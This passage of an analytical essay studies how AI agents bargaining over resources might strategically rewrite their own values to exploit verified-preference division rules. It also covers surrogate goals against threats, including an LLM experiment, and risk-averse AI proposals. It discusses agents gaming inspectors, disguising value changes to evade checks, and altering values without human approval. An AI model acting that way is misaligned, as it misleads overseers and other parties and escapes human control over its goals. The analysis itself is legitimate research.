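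Many firms combined the methods. Managers made real cuts during the year, saw how far earnings had risen, and then used the accounts to make up any shortfall. If an inspector overlooks small errors, an AI agent could similarly change its values partway and exaggerate the rest.

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) re-examined this evidence in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* Their results support many of the earlier conclusions, but they also found that the trends depend on some choices of research design and that firms substituted one method for the other less after the Act. Tighter scrutiny probably turns some false reporting into real changes, but not necessarily one for one. AI agents may also be more reluctant than firms to make real changes, because a firm can restore its advertising budget next year, while an agent that has changed its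 values may no longer want the old ones back.

### How inspections can hurt honest agents

B prefers inspection if everything else stays the same, but a divider that trusts its inspector may drop a rule that was protecting honest agents.

Some strategyproof rules are better for B than equal slices. Suppose each agent starts with half of each region, and the divider swaps X for Y, one for one, whenever one agent says it prefers X and the other says it doesn't mind taking Y instead. In the running example, A ends up with Y and B with X, just as under the Nash rule with honest reports. Lying can't help either agent, because it can only block a swap the agent would have liked or cause one it dislikes. B therefore gets 70 points, and A can't profit by reducing B's points.

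Suppose the divider hires an inspector, decides that lying is no longer a problem, and adopts the Nash rule because it is more efficient in other cases. A changes its values to 66.7, and B's share falls to 52.5. The inspector has made no mistakes, but B is 17.5 points worse off than when the divider relied on reports.

Agents can also use public inspection results to put pressure on one another. An agent that claims it will refuse less than $80 out of $100 might be bluffing, but once an inspector confirms the preference, an ordinary rival does best to concede the $80. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns of a similar effect among AIs that can verify each other's decision procedures, which may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

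Agents may also commit before seeing each other's commitments. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, and each discovers too late that the other has done the same. To reduce this risk, each AI could have its successor give way if the other side has made an incompatible demand. But a rival that knew about this condition could exploit it by demanding more, so each AI may leave it out.

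A divider could avoid these problems by keeping the results to itself, but B would still lose a way to protect itself. When the division relied on reports, B could claim to value X at only 51, which left A little room to exaggerate and kept B's share worth about 68.6. An inspector would find that B really values X at 70, and A could then change its own value for X to 66.7, leaving B with 52.5.

To get its protection back, B would have to actually come to value X at 51. Even if A responded by moving to just below 51, B's share would be worth 68.6 multiplied by B's own retained fraction. This is better than the 52.5 B gets by keeping its values only if the fraction is above about 0.77. At 0.9, B gets 61.7 by its old values, 6.9 less than it could have kept by lying. At 0.7, B does better to keep its values.

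B needs this protection only if A would really change its values. When A's retained fraction is below 0.78, no change benefits A, so B gets its 70 points without having to defend them. B then does better with inspection than under a regime in which both sides can lie.

Miller and colleagues give a more general example of an agent that is worse off because it can't lie. An AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one that knows it is weak destroys it, and one that is unsure only raids the surrounding fields. If everyone knows that the AI might lie, the attacker learns nothing from its statements and always raids. If everyone knows that it can't lie, the AI announces when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 10 from a raid and 100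 if the castle is destroyed. It then always loses 10 if it can lie, but loses 50 on average if it can't.

An inspection that measures attitudes to risk can hurt agents that really are risk-averse. Agents can't express such attitudes through points, but in the earlier case of a single good, an agent with a square-root utility got a third of the good by reporting truthfully and half by claiming to be risk-neutral. If an inspector finds the agent's actual preferences, the agent has to accept a third or really become risk-neutral. Becoming risk-neutral benefits the agent by its old values only if its retained fraction is above about 0.82.

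Such agents may become common because some researchers want developers to create them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value additional resources less and less. In its main example, the AI's utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe. People could pay it a small sum to cooperate instead of rebelling, even if its goals turned out to be bad.

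If the Nash rule divided a million dollars between this AI and a risk-neutral agent according to their verified preferences, the AI would receive the amount w that maximises (1 − e^(−0.01w))(1,000,000 − w), which is about $921. The AI would lose little by its own standards, because $921 already gives it 99.99 percent of its maximum possible utility. The agent with the square-root utility loses more by its own standards, since its utility falls from 0.71 with half of the good to 0.58 with a third.

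Forethought argues that an AI with the first kind of preference probably wouldn't reason its way out of it, because the preference is consistent, nobody can exploit it through a series of bets, and facing the same gamble many times gives the AI no reason to start accepting it. But these arguments only cover what the AI would conclude by reflecting on its preferences, so they don't rule out a change that a divider rewards with a larger share. An agent that is only mildly risk-averse would be more tempted by that reward.

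### Remedies and their costs

A divider could ignore recent changes by using the values agents held at an earlier date. If last year's copy of A values each region at 50, A gains nothing by changing to 66.7 the day before the division.

Dividing resources by the values agents held on a set date works best if nobody expects the date. If a divider announces that it will use the values agents hold on 1 January, agents will change their values before then, much as agents in DiGiovanni's model make commitments before they bargain. A surprise date in the past would prevent this once. After that, agents would have reason to always hold the values that win them more resources, although living with those values for longer might be worse for them.

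An earlier date also penalises agents that have honestly changed their minds. Suppose B valued X at 30 and Y at 70 on the recorded date, but has since learned more about both regions and now values X at 70 and Y at 30. The divider gives B all of Y, which is now worth only 30 to B. A's manipulation could never have pushed B below 50, so in this case the earlier date hurts B more than the manipulation could have.

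Averaging an agent's values over several years would be a compromise. If A held its new values for only the last year of a ten-year average, the divider would put A's valuation of X at 51.7, and A's share would be worth 51.6 by its old values instead of 62.5. A could recover some of the difference by changing more drastically, though this would probably damage its aims more. But an honest change would count for just as little, so if B had changed its mind a year ago, it would still get Y.

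To treat honest changes fairly, a divider would have to find out why each agent changed. Research on company accounts suggests that this is difficult. Cohen and colleagues had to infer manipulation from a statistical model, and they acknowledge that their measure may include differences with innocent causes. A firm may cut its advertising to meet a target or because it found that the advertising didn't work. Such a measure can reveal a trend across thousands of firms but is weak evidence against any one of them.

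An AI's training records might be better evidence, if its developer kept them and didn't alter them. Even so, a fairly accurate test could wrong many agents. Suppose 100 agents have recently changed their values, 10 of them for strategic reasons, and the inspector judges each case correctly 90 percent of the time. It will identify 9 of the 10 but also wrongly accuse 9 of the other 90, so half the agents it accuses will be innocent. Sometimes there is no motive to find, as when a developer keeps copying whichever agents bring back the most land.

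With a strategyproof rule, the divider can use the agents' current values without asking where they came from, but the rule misses some of the gains from dividing by values. The one-for-one swap loses none of these gains when A values the regions equally. But if A has always valued X at 60, both agents prefer X, so they don't swap, and each gets 50. Under the Nash rule, A would still get 50, but B would get 58.3.

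A different exchange rate would help in this case. If the divider prices X at 65 and Y at 35, B can trade its half of Y for about 27 percent of X, and both agents end up with 53.8. But the agents will trade at this rate only when one values X at more than 65 and the other at less. If A valued X at 50 and B valued it at 60, both would prefer Y at these prices and nobody would trade, so B would miss the 10 points it could have gained from a one-for-one swap.

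The divider could choose the rate after inspecting the agents, but A would then have a reason to change its values to get a better rate, as it does under the Nash rule. Economists proved in the 1990s that this conflict is unavoidable in a wide range of exchanges between two agents, because any strategyproof rule that is always efficient lets one of them dictate the outcome. In the limiting case, equal slices are immune to every manipulation but ignore the differences that made dividing by values worthwhile.

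Which rule is better for B depends on the agents it expects to meet. If they don't share its preference for X, the one-for-one swap gives B everything the Nash rule would, with no risk of manipulation. If they share it less strongly, the swap leaves B with 50, and B would do at least as well under the Nash rule even if the other agents changed their values.

### Surrogate goals

An agent can also change its values to make threats less harmful, rather than to get a larger share. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent adopt a *surrogate goal*, something it didn't previously care about, so that others will threaten this instead of what it originally valued. In Baumann's example, Alice worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money, so she makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82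 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to create the sphere instead. Alice may still give him the money, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, she stays alive.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that handles such decisions, and he makes it care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing the advertising. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs it the same and is just as likely to work.

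Suppose Bob's agent gives in to threats 50 percent of the time, the competitor carries out its threat whenever the agent refuses, and the advertising would cost Bob $1,000. With the surrogate goal, the competitor still has a 50 percent chance of getting the market to itself, but Bob's expected loss from the advertising falls from $500 to zero.

Like A's change to 66.7, this is a real change that benefits the agent by its original values. But A gains at B's expense, while Bob avoids a loss without making the competitor worse off. A well-chosen surrogate goal also doesn't affect how resources are divided. Platinum spheres of that exact size almost never occur, so caring about them doesn't change how much an agent values X and Y. An inspector could confirm this by comparing the agent's valuations before and after the change, without having to establish its motives.

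Surrogate goals also depend on something like an inspection, because the threatener has to believe in them. If Alice only pretends to care about the sphere and Bob notices, he will threaten her life instead. If she really changes but he doesn't believe her, she is no worse off, since she still responds to threats against her life the same way. Baumann points out that once Alice has changed, she has a strong reason to hide her new goal, because revealing it invites threats, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. She may also want to drop the new goal or protect it with another surrogate, so she would have to commit to keeping it.

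Threats against the surrogate goal should be as attractive to the threatener as threats against the original goal. If they work less well, Bob might punish Alice for adopting the surrogate goal by harming what she originally cared about. If they work better, she will face more of them. This balance is hard to achieve and may not last. For example, creating the sphere could become easier as mining technology improves. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that in most settings at least one side won't know exactly how attractive the two kinds of threat are.

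Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They prepared 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. Each scenario had three versions: the ordinary threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per threat and compared how often it gave in to each version.

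Simply instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 to respond to threats of burning money as it would to ordinary threats worked best. A three-step procedure did almost as well. In it, a model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

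The methods differed more in their side effects. The researchers also tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire, and the models should have behaved as before. The three-step procedure shifted their decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while training shifted them by about 9 points. An agent that changes its values to win a larger share could lose part of its old aims through similar side effects. The three-step procedure avoids most of these effects because it leaves the model unchanged and puts the surrogate goal in the surrounding software, but an inspector that examined only the model would miss that goal.

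The models in these tests, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far weaker than current ones. The experiments also covered only the agents that receive threats, so they don't show whether threateners would switch to targeting the surrogate goal.

An agent might still exploit a surrogate goal to get more for itself. If failed negotiations will no longer do it real harm, it has less reason to keep its demands modest. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and expects other agents to reject arrangements that encourage higher demands. The agent's restraint may depend on whether it adopts the surrogate goal before setting its demands. If it does, it cares about the threats those demands might provoke. If it sets its demands first and leaves a successor with the surrogate goal to face the threats, it lacks that reason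 for restraint.

Surrogate goals are also a reason not to forbid AIs from ever changing their values. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who prohibit any change without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, an AI that obeyed the rule could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when an AI can't consult any humans. But an agent that wanted a larger share would then have reason to disguise a different change of values as a surrogate goal, so other agents would need to check that its valuations and demands had stayed the same.
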